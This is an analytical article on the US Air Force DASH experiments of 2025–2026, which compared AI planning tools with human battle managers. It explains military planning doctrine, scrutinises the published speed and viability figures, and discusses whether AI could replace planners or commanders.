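# The Debate over Replacing Human Military Planners with AI after the 2026 DASH Results

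## How military plans are made and what the DASH experiments were

On January 5, 2026, Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada published an account of DASH-3, an experiment that gave artificial intelligence (AI) tools and military personnel the same kinds of simulated combat tasks. The best tool was faster than the people and made fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

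DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, a series of experiments that the US Air Force began in 2025. The "planners" in these experiments were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Military planning also includes work that takes days or weeks and decisions that only a commander may make.

### Commanders, staffs and courses of action

A military headquarters divides planning between a commander and a staff. The commander has legal authority over a force, including the power to discipline its members, and is responsible for how it is used. Planners are the staff members who study the problem, prepare options and write the orders. They may recommend an option, but they have no authority to order anyone to carry it out.

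The *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) summarises a seven-step planning process from U.S. Air Force doctrine, the service's official guidance on how to operate. The commander starts the process in line with direction from higher headquarters. The staff then analyses the mission to establish what higher headquarters wants, what resources are available, what limits apply and what further tasks the mission implies. Throughout, the staff works from the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants.

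Next the staff develops courses of action (COAs). Each COA is a proposed way of carrying out a military task, including the forces, weapons, routes and timing. Planners wargame each COA, which here means they discuss how the enemy and the conditions might upset the plan in a structured "what if" session, and then improve it. They assess each COA separately against criteria that reflect the commander's intent before comparing them. The commander hears the options and the staff's recommendation, then approves one COA, which the staff turns into an order.

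The doctrine also states that "the value of planning is often greater than the plan itself." A staff that has argued over how a plan could fail is better able to change it when it does. Software that supplies finished options saves time, but the staff may then argue less about how the plan could fail.

### One air strike, from task to order

Suppose a joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in a campaign, wants aircraft to fly safely over a stretch of coast covered by an enemy surface-to-air missile battery. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what happens next. Targeting specialists study the battery as a system and may conclude that its fire control radar is the part to disable. Intelligence agencies check the evidence about the site. The staff, with advice from military lawyers, confirms that the radar still matters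 to the commander's objectives and that the law of war permits an attack. The staff then ranks the radar against every other candidate target, and the commander approves the list in whole or in part.

Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the chance that it will work and the harm it might do to people and property nearby. The air component commander, usually a general, directs the campaign's air forces from an air operations center. Its staff matches the target with available aircraft and adds the mission to an air tasking order, which assigns missions to units for a 24-hour period. The squadron checks the coordinates, plans the flight and carries out the strike. For a planned mission, the air component commander delegates the authority to engage to the crew, who must still follow the rules of engagement, the directives on when and how US forces may fight. Afterwards, analysts assess whether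 the attack had the effect the commander wanted, and planners use their findings in the next round.

Preparing one such order usually takes 72 to 96 hours. A new order takes effect every day, so the staff normally works on about five at once. Crews fly one while analysts assess the previous day's. Three more are in preparation, and the newest of these is little more than a set of objectives.

If a second launcher appears after the order has gone out, the operations center turns to dynamic targeting, a six-step process nicknamed the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect the launcher. Operators confirm what it is, determine its exact location and keep it under watch. The staff picks a weapon, checks the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians, and gets approval. A crew receives the order to attack, and sensors are then used to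 check the effect.

The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* says that all this can happen within minutes, and that it is a misperception that every request needs three or four days' notice. The "target" step can be the slowest because it includes so many checks and choices. Among them are choosing a weapon and building an option around it, two of the decisions that the Air Force gave to software in 2025.

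### Battle management, campaigns and strategy

Battle management means directing forces during a fight by matching aircraft, weapons and support to tasks as the situation changes. It takes place over minutes or hours. *C2 Terms of Reference* (2023), published by the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, gives the example of a battle manager who decides where to send the next scrambled fighters when several lanes need help.

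Campaign planning takes weeks or longer. In an air operations center, one team of strategists builds the overall air plan, and another writes the guidance for the period from ten days to 24 hours before execution. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* places air tasking orders at the operational level of command and battle management at the tactical level below it. Strategy is above both and concerns whether to fight a war and for what purpose. The people who decide these questions are mostly civilians. Congress declares war, and the President and the defense secretary set strategic objectives.

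Staff planners and the generals they serve therefore work mainly at the operational level, though the most senior commanders also advise on strategy. Battle managers work at the tactical level, at consoles on the ground or aboard radar aircraft, and many are junior. At the July 2025 round of DASH, DefenseScoop interviewed a captain, a staff sergeant and a senior airman for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Breaking Defense reported that one participant in DASH-3 was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

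Their work does overlap with a planner's. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace but, "like any good staff officer," must "package the options for the general." "Human planners" is thus a fair description of what these people did during the experiment, although nobody in DASH-3 planned a campaign, and the term only loosely describes the jobs they hold.

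### The Advanced Battle Management System and its model of decisions

DASH grew out of a much larger effort to connect the American armed forces' sensors, headquarters and weapons. The Pentagon calls this goal Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. With such a network, a Navy radar could supply a target to an Air Force bomber or an Army missile battery. The Air Force's contribution is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* describes it as covering the whole path from sensor to shooter, including the decisions along the way. The Air Force calls the wider collection of systems it is assembling for this purpose the DAF Battle Network, after the Department of the Air Force.

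Officials told FedScoop that companies had demonstrated sophisticated products built on flawed or outdated models of battle management, which could lead commanders to make bad decisions faster. The Air Force responded with the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, Zall divided command and control into 52 subfunctions, each describing one choice that a person makes and the information it requires. They fall under battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 subfunctions, including generating courses of action.

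Zall defends the model by arguing that calling battle management an art ends discussion just where technology could help. "We're adding science to a process that had long been considered an ‘art,’" he told Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*. Once engineers can see the separate choices, they can ask which ones suit a machine and which need a person. The approach assumes that a battle manager's judgement can be split into separate decisions without being lost, and that good answers to each add up to a good plan. Zall told DefenseScoop that he was not sure the model had transformed the modernisation effort yet, and he described it as a theory to test by experiment.

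DASH-3 offers limited evidence about planners because its task, which involved courses of action, came from a list of battle management subfunctions. At a 2024 event transcribed in the Mitchell Institute's *Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems* (2024), a speaker from the ABMS effort described planning, command and battle management as distinct decision domains. The planning model, which the team had worked on with the Navy, had 12 subfunctions of its own.

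A "battle course of action" is also narrower than the COA that a staff prepares for a commander. By Henley's definition, the software starts with a weapon or other capability that has already been matched to an intended effect, and adds whatever else the mission needs to support it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* includes Ohlund's example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs its own mix of refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defences. Software can lay out many such paths, with their timing. By then, a person or another program has already judged the target worth attacking and chosen what to attack it with.

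The Air Force wants separate microservices for each subfunction. A microservice is a small program that does one job and exchanges data with other programs through an agreed interface, so engineers can replace it without rebuilding the whole system. The battle manager would see options on a screen while several microservices ran in the background. In May 2026 the Air Force linked microservices for three subfunctions into a single workflow, using tools from different companies and a coordinating program from its own research laboratory, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported. The three rounds in 2025 had tested the subfunctions one at a time.

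### The DASH series

The ABMS Cross-Functional Team, the office responsible for the Transformational Model, led the series. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, built the simulated battles and hosted the events. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance and workload. According to Brown, the ABMS team and the laboratory had already held a similar sprint in September 2024. The series has continued since, and Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes a round in July 2026.

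All three rounds in 2025 took place in downtown Las Vegas, at a site where the squadron does unclassified work. Certifying new software for a classified network can take months, so using this site made it much easier for companies to bring in tools they had just written. It also made it easier for allies to take part. However, it made the experiments somewhat less realistic, since the participants in DASH-3 had to work with approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use.

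The rounds were two-week coding sprints. Companies sent teams of developers, whom the Air Force has not named, and the squadron entered a team of its own. At DASH-2, which DefenseScoop observed in part, developers often sat next to the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and revised their code based on what they heard. Some tried the simulation themselves, with instruction from airmen. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said this had taught the vendors "to speak the language" of the people who would use the tools.

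| Round | Date | Subfunction | Question for the software | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Which actions toward this object are possible, permissible and desirable? | Four industry, one Air Force |
| DASH-2 | July 2025 | Match effectors | Which available weapon system would best destroy this target? | Six industry, one Air Force |
| DASH-3 | September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | What supporting forces, routes and timing does the mission need? | Six industry, one Air Force |

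The "entity" in DASH-1 could be something to attack, someone to rescue or a unit to resupply. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a test in two phases. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and training, then a similar one with the new software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the ABMS team at the time, reported that people using the software took, on average, one-seventh as long to decide as they had without it. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided humans and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

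Cannon presented these figures as an initial analysis. They are ratios, and Henley's account gives neither the underlying times nor the number of crews. Every crew also used the software second, after practicing on a comparable problem. That would have made the tools look somewhat better than they were, though practice alone would hardly account for a seven-fold change.

DASH-2 focused on choosing weapons. The scenario was a generic fight between a blue side and a red side, and the available forces included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Mohan explained that such choices are slow to make by hand because one task may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them. The software returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons for the ranking, and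 the battle manager chose from it. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the tools were about as accurate as people.

DASH-3 required the full package of supporting forces, routes and timing. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. The Air Force judged the answers on viability and tactical validity, meaning roughly whether a force could carry out the course of action and whether its tactics were sound. It scored the best software at 97 percent and the people at 48 percent.

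## What the DASH results measured

The claim that software outperformed people in DASH rests on three measurements: how quickly each produced courses of action, how many each produced, and what share the Air Force judged viable. A tool can produce many courses of action very quickly even if few of them are viable. Viability is also a modest standard, since a force can carry out a viable plan and still lose.

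Nearly all the figures come from the organisations that ran the experiments. Henley, who published most of them, works in public affairs for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, and the officers who supplied the figures lead the programme. That is no reason to disbelieve the figures, but they are highlights from press releases and interviews, without the underlying data.

### DASH-2: faster plans with subtle faults

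Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, described the July 2025 round to reporters that September. He said people working without the software had produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted this into a 400-fold difference in speed, since people averaged about 320 seconds per COA and the software about 0.8 seconds.

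The figure of 400 multiplies two gains. The software delivered its set of plans 120 times faster, in 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes, and the set was 3.3 times as large. A battle manager who needs one good option quickly benefits from the speed but perhaps hardly at all from the additional plans.

Colonel Ohlund gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure for the same round, saying the machines had made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The official release put the software's time at under ten seconds, so Ohlund's figure implies that people working without AI took less than three minutes. That matches neither Claude's 16 minutes nor the roughly ten minutes that one battle manager, Senior Airman Besner Carranza, gave for the run without AI. Ohlund may have averaged in slower tools or counted the time people spent reading the options. The Air Force has not explained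 the difference.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Thick cloud can block the heat that such a sensor detects, so the plan could fail even with a suitable aircraft, enough fuel and a weapon within range. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left developers no time to build in checks. Captain Mohan also saw inaccurate results and messages that the tools failed to recognise, and he thought the Air Force could organise its data better. One company complained that it had struggled to combine data from different sources and asked the government to release the data earlier.

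The press release, published a few days before Claude spoke, said that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance." The War Zone noted the contrast in tone, but the two accounts can both be true, because software that matched people would also produce many bad plans if people's plans often failed. According to the U.S. Department of War, one algorithm scored 70 percent for the validity of its recommendations, and the department estimated that a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent. The Air Force published no percentage for the people in DASH-2, so it is unclear how accurate "on par" was.

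The War Zone's headline called the faults hallucinations, a word that usually refers to something a model has made up, such as a nonexistent missile. Claude described an omission. The weapon was real, but the software had left the weather out of its calculation. The difference matters for DASH-3, where the Air Force reported seeing no hallucinations.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48 percent

The problems in the third round were harder. They spanned air, sea, space, cyberspace and electronic warfare, and participants had an hour to solve them, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Beforehand, the people and the software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, with the probability that each would defeat a given target.

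Henley reported that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute to produce courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and the routes, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard. The Air Force had reported roughly equal error rates for people and software in both earlier rounds, so this was the first time it claimed a large advantage in quality for the software.

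The published times are inconsistent. Ohlund said that the machine's recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods." If that means 90 percent less time, 19 minutes becomes one minute and 54 seconds. Getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95 percent, but "up to" implies that 90 percent was the largest saving. If the phrase literally means 1.9 times the speed, the result is ten minutes. The 90 percent may come from a different baseline, or from a measurement that included a person's time at the screen. It is also unclear whether people needed 19 minutes for one COA or for a set of them. The software was much faster on any of these readings, but nobody outside the programme can work out by how much.

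Ohlund said that his team had observed no hallucinations. This is plausible, because the organisers watched for them and, as Breaking Defense pointed out, tying a generative model to a fixed set of verified data is a well-known way to prevent them. Ohlund presumably meant invented facts, however, and a plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud would fail without containing any. Henley defines hallucinations more broadly as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs," which would seem to include the best tool's failed plans. Ohlund also said that the risk remained, particularly with large language models that lack training in military jargon and acronyms.

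First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions." She meant that they were useful starting points that a person still had to finish. Her remark is consistent with the 97 percent figure, since a viable plan can still need work, and she may have been using one of the weaker tools. But it suggests that an experienced officer would have changed some of the plans that passed the Air Force's test before sending them out.

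### How fair was the comparison?

The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general. Choosing the best of several scores tends to inflate the result. If seven equally good tools each produced a viable plan 70 percent of the time, and graders scored 20 plans from each, some tools would score higher than others by luck. The top score would average about 83 percent, and there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one tool scored 85 percent or more.

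Luck matters less as the number of plans grows. With 300 independent plans from each tool, the top score in this example would average about 74 percent. Even with 20 plans, a tool would reach 95 percent or more only about one time in 20. Selecting the top scorer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in DASH-3, and the best tool was probably much better than the people at this task. Buyers also have good reason to focus on the best tool, since they can choose it over the others. The usual way to correct for selection is to test the winner again on new problems and report the second score. It would also help to know how the best human crew did, because the gap between the best software and the best people might be quite different.

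The winning company's developers did a good deal of preparation by hand. They put the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something their software could use. The 97 percent score therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, while the time of under a minute apparently excludes the preparation. In a real headquarters, staff could do some of this work before a crisis and reuse it many times, but they would have to redo part of it whenever the enemy fielded a new jammer or the commander changed the guidance.

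The people had the same 20 pages in their original form, and Ohlund said that they often forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget." If memory was the main difficulty, a well-organised reference table might have narrowed the gap without any AI. As far as the Air Force has said, DASH-3 had no group of people working with cleaned-up data and ordinary software, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the planning algorithm from that of the cleaned-up data.

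The people were also at a disadvantage because the problems were unfamiliar. Most had trained for Air Force air operations, and Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately pushed them outside their normal training. The same problem had come up in DASH-2, where Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' weapons. Breaking Defense fairly replies that the software had no experience of joint operations either. And if a future war requires battle managers to combine ships, satellites and jammers, their difficulty with such problems is a weakness that the Air Force needs to know about. Still, a score of 48 percent on unfamiliar problems is weak evidence of how the same people would do on an ordinary airstrike, or of how a team with a naval officer and an electronic warfare specialist would have done on these problems.

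Critics could make too much of the enlisted airman with two years' training. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the operators included both younger and more senior people, and that the organisers rotated them through the experiment. One junior participant would not pull a large group's score down to 48 percent, but one or two could matter in a small group, and the group's size is not public.

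The organisers also deliberately put the human participants under stress by urgently demanding a plan. This seems reasonable for battle management, since a real fight would put people under stress but not software. But it makes the result less informative about staff planning that takes days, when people can look things up, sleep and ask a colleague to check a plan for flaws.

Weather is a more serious gap because it was the problem in Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers used "white carding," in which a person announces an event, such as a closed airfield or a delay, and the participants respond. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media that weather had been an important part of the round, but Ohlund told Henley that it had not been a primary focus. Either way, the 97 percent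 cannot show that developers had fixed the earlier fault, because announcing that an airfield has closed does not test whether software can match a sensor to the cloud over a target.

Most of these problems favoured the software, and their combined effect could be large. The results still support a narrower but important finding. After two weeks of coding and careful data preparation, at least one tool produced sound plans for unfamiliar problems far more reliably than the military personnel who tried the same kind of task under pressure.

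### What the Air Force has not published

DASH-3 appears to have no public technical report. The Air Force has not said how many people took part, how many problems they solved or how many plans it scored. If the 97 percent figure is simply the share of plans that passed, rounded to a whole number, the best tool must have submitted at least 29 plans, because one failure in 28 would round to 96 percent. But 29 plans could all be answers to three or four problems, and a tool that suited those problems would score higher than it would on a wider range of problems.

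The human score could be quite uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that people submitted 25 plans and 12 passed (48 percent). The usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 28 to 68 percent. Even the top of that range is well below the AI score of 97 percent, so a small sample would not reverse the result, but it would make the size of the advantage hard to estimate.

The Air Force has also not said who graded the plans, what rules they followed or whether they knew which plans came from software. An older Army experiment shows how organisers can hide a plan's origin from graders. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of CADET, a program that expanded a commander's rough sketch of an operation into a detailed schedule for a brigade or division. The experimenters prepared 20 packages from five scenarios,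 some with plans by human staff and others with plans made using CADET. They disguised half of each kind to look like the other.

Nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four packages each without being told how they were made. The experimenters assigned the packages at random and never gave a judge two plans for the same scenario. On a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. A human staff needed two to eight hours to produce a plan. CADET took about 20 seconds, and a user typically had a satisfactory product in five to 30 minutes, including time for review and changes.

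Kott and colleagues concluded that the software had saved time without loss of quality, but their sample was too small to establish that firmly. The grades had a standard deviation of about two points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a full point. The judges also disagreed about the same plan, and some marked CADET's schedules down because they thought staff officers had wasted time on excessive detail. If senior officers differ this much, a label such as "viable" depends partly on who applies it. Two graders per plan, and a figure for how often they agreed, would have made the DASH-3 scores much easier to interpret.

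The Air Force also has not released the scores of the other tools in DASH-3, so it is unclear whether most of them performed this well or only one company's did. DASH-3 compared people with software, and the Air Force has not published a score for people working with the software, although the experiment's stated purpose is to build teams of people and machines. A person might raise the tool's 97 percent score by catching its remaining errors, or lower it by replacing good plans with worse ones. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace planners on its own. Generating COAs was one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management.

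### The work of checking many plans

Speed creates a problem because somebody has to decide which plans are sound. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those 300 are valid, 90 are invalid. At 90 percent, 30 are invalid, and even at the 97 percent reported for DASH-3, nine are. These figures are illustrations, since the Air Force has not said whether the tool with 70 percent validity was one of those two.

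If a battle manager needed two minutes to check each COA, checking the 300 for a single problem would take ten hours. Checking those for all 20 problems would take 200 hours, although the software produced them in one hour. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check only eight of the software's COAs in the 16 minutes that people needed to write three.

Reviewers may not need to check every plan, because a commander wants only a few good options. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. If 70 percent of plans are valid and the errors are independent, a reviewer who starts at the top of the list will find a valid plan after one or two checks on average, in about three minutes. The chance that the first three are all invalid is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 percent. On these assumptions, the tool would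 still save a good deal of work even with 30 percent of its plans invalid.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. One adjustment would have raised an algorithm's validity from 70 percent to more than 90, which means that at least two-thirds of its bad recommendations had a common cause. If a program ignores cloud cover, every infrared weapon it recommends may be wrong on a cloudy day. Ranking can make this worse. An infrared missile with an excellent record in clear skies will look better than the alternatives because the program has not counted the weather against it, so the bad options may collect at the top of the list, where the reviewer looks first.

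Software can filter out errors like this once somebody knows about them. A short rule could reject any infrared weapon when the cloud is too thick, and it would check 6,000 plans almost instantly. Claude expected developers to add such factors eventually. Because the bad plans share a cause, one repair removes many of them. But a filter catches only the kinds of mistake its developers thought of. The reviewer has to catch the rest, and people easily miss subtle errors in a plausible plan.

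There is also a good argument for producing many plans even if people read only a few. Ohlund wants software to explore a wide range of possibilities so that some remain open as the battle changes, and he said the extra options would let commanders run several kill chains at once. Mucheberger said that when he needed sensors on something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. He valued seeing an option he would not have considered, and one such option is worth more than a hundred small variations on the same route. Counting solutions does not show how many are new options and how many are small variations, and the Air Force has not reported how different the 300 were from each other.

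### The 2026 rounds

The Air Force has held at least two more rounds since it published the DASH-3 results, and it has released less data about them. The May 2026 experiment used linked tools, and the Air Force called it MASH because it combined multiple decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, told Henley that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, he said, they completed five or six in the same time, or about eight to 12 minutes each.

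This is one officer's estimate, and his team had a week's practice between the two runs. The developers also sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that the volume and quality of the COAs rose markedly in the second week. Better software and more experienced users could both have contributed. The airmen and Space Force personnel who worked with the developers were also the expert evaluators of the tools, so their judgements were not independent of the developers.

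Henley's account does not say what share of the May plans were viable. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in an article published in July, that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends resembled those of the previous rounds. Quality matters more when tools work in sequence, because an error in one can spoil the work of the next. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects them along the way, all three will be right in only 73 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent. A high score for one function tested alone therefore does not show that a plan depending on several functions will be equally reliable.

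Another DASH round followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The department announced the results on September 8 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). This time the Air Force Research Laboratory used software to measure each trial as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, and to show the results to operators and developers. Frost said the data supported the view that a well-designed human-machine team frees up an operator's mental capacity. The official release, by Henley, contains no times, viability scores or workload figures.

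| Round | Published gain in speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | People with software decided 7 times as fast | Error rates about equal |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Software 16 times as fast, or 120 times by Claude's figures | Error rates about equal |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Software more than 19 times as fast, or 10 times if "90% faster" means 90% less time | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
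| MASH, May 2026 | People with software completed 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | None | None |

The gains are much smaller in the two rounds where the published figure includes the people using the software. The tasks differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but a gap like this is to be expected, because once a program needs only seconds, people spend most of the remaining time reading, checking and choosing. If a tool cuts 19 minutes of planning to one minute and a battle manager then spends five minutes checking the result, the whole job takes six minutes, which is about three times faster. Making the software ten times faster again would save less than another minute.

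The July scenarios also moved towards problems that are harder to score. They included changes to the rules of engagement during the fight, and Ohlund said that participants had to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer." Graders can check fairly objectively whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target, but whether to risk that aircraft to save a damaged ship depends on what the commander is willing to lose. Two planners could make opposite choices and both produce viable plans.

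## What it would mean to replace a planner or a general

People who say that AI could "replace" military planners may mean that a machine can do a task people used to do, that a headquarters needs fewer people, or that a machine would have the authority to decide. Each claim needs different evidence. A timed comparison such as DASH-3 can show that software is good at a task. To show that a headquarters can manage without some of its planners, someone would have to run one with fewer people and see how well it worked. No test score can show that a machine has authority, because a commander's authority comes from law and appointment rather than from skill at planning.

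Any of these changes can happen without the others. A staff may use software to draft its orders and move every officer to other work. A headquarters could lose half its planners while the same general still makes every decision. Software can also play the part of a commander without having authority over any real unit. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a training exercise in which faculty at the US Army's Command and General Staff College used a large language model as the higher headquarters.

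### From press release to headline

The Air Force's January 5, 2026 release presented DASH-3 mainly as an exercise in cooperation. Its title described "a collaborative effort across borders," and Henley quoted a Canadian captain on the value of allies before giving any results. The comparison with human planners came about halfway through. *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* (Smith, 2026), published the next day, also began with the allies.

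Breaking Defense led with the comparison, under a headline about AI tools outperforming human planners, but immediately explained that the result was for the best of several tools, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover. It also went back to Colonel Ohlund for caveats. The Defense Post's *AI Beats Human Planners in DASH 3 Battle Planning Challenge* dropped those qualifications from its headline, although the article described companies working "side by side with operators." Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) described the briefing package of about 20 pages as "hundreds of pages." The mistake matters because most people can read 20 pages in an hour, while hundreds of pages would make the low human score look like a limit of human memory that better training or a clearer layout could not fix.

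The headlines were fair about one task, but a reader could easily take them to be about jobs, because "planner" is a job title as well as a word for someone who was planning that day.

On January 19 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, quoted the geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman, who compared the tools to "extremely fast, tireless assistants." She said that people judge the options, choose one and take responsibility, and that "the machine does not command." That accurately describes DASH-3, where the organisers had decided beforehand that the software would only produce options. The experiment therefore could not test whether a machine was fit to command.

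Neither Breaking Defense nor ClearanceJobs suggested that the results applied to generals. Writers who asked about commanders mostly relied on other evidence. In December 2025, before the DASH-3 figures came out, RealClearWire (2025) discussed DASH-2 and imagined a commander looking at rows of ranked solutions. He might once have asked his staff for three plans, but now "the machine has given him thousands." The article concluded that AI would be the commander's partner. DASH-2 does support the claim about the number of options, but the software's users in that round were battle managers choosing weapons, and the round did not test how a commander would perform without a staff.

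An article in The Jerusalem Post argues that whether AI will replace the human commander is the wrong question. Drawing on the war in Ukraine and Israel's recent operations, it says that AI in a headquarters filters information and generates courses of action while the commander remains "the sole decision-maker." It accepts, however, that commanders delegate a little authority to drones that cannot wait for a distant headquarters and already make tactical decisions within set limits. DASH-3 supports the point about generating courses of action but offers no evidence about how a general would choose among them, or about drones acting alone.

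Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, mention speculation that commanders will become the agents of advanced AI, carrying out strategies that work but that no person can understand. They reject the idea for the near term. DASH-3 does not support it either, because its problems were tactical, lasted an hour and came with a commander's intent written by people. Stassis (July 2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reported that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, favoured giving machines some of the work of human operators. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a general-interest essay, argued that strategic air power had failed against Iran even with AI's help. If Arquilla is right, better courses of action would not have fixed the problem, because a force can succeed in every strike and still not achieve its government's aims in the war.

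### What the participants and officers said

Ohlund's statement that no tool was ready for use, or could replace planners by itself, referred to 2025 software. Breaking Defense pointed out that developers could write more microservices for the other 12 steps of battle management. If they succeeded, software could do most of a battle manager's tasks. In the Air Force's model, however, battle command is a separate group of decisions, and Ohlund told Henley that the gains in speed and accuracy would come "while still allowing humans to make the final decisions."

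Lieutenant Nguyen, who called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions," also told Henley that "the AI didn't replace us." Her experience is good evidence that the tools helped with a task, but it does not show whether the Air Force will need as many people like her. A battle manager who only has to finish plans can handle more of them, so a service that wanted the same number of plans could employ fewer battle managers.

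In September 2025, General Claude gave Breaking Defense two reasons for keeping a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future": somebody had to make sure the plans were viable, and somebody had to make the decision. The first reason depends on how good the software is, and it weakened a few months later when the best tool in DASH-3 scored far higher on viability than the people did. Even so, people may find it easier to spot a flaw in a finished plan than to write a good plan from scratch. The second reason would remain even if every plan were viable, because a commander would still have to choose among them and accept the risk.

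The Pentagon's stated aim is to give commanders and staffs virtual assistants that free them to think about strategy, as Breaking Defense reported after DASH-1. This aim is a policy, which a later administration could change without new experiments.

### Planning tasks outside DASH

The most detailed account of AI in ordinary staff work is an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Captain Chris Lajeunesse and two fellow captains, who served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and possible changes of plan. Intelligence and fire support officers added details. Transcription software recorded them, and 30 minutes later an AI tool that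 had learned the structure of Army orders had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order.

The tactical ideas came from people, and the software put them into the required format. It extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send a usable warning order to its battalions within an hour. The executive officer also asked it for awkward questions to take into a meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

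The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say this was much faster than most brigades manage, but they give no times for other brigades. Army headquarters are supposed to use only a third of the available time and leave the rest to their subordinates, so a brigade that takes 23 hours should leave its battalions about 46 hours.

The software also gave units the wrong designations, reversed phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement), invented plausible names for control measures and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors before they could cause a missed meeting or lead one unit to fire on another, but the account cannot include errors that nobody caught.

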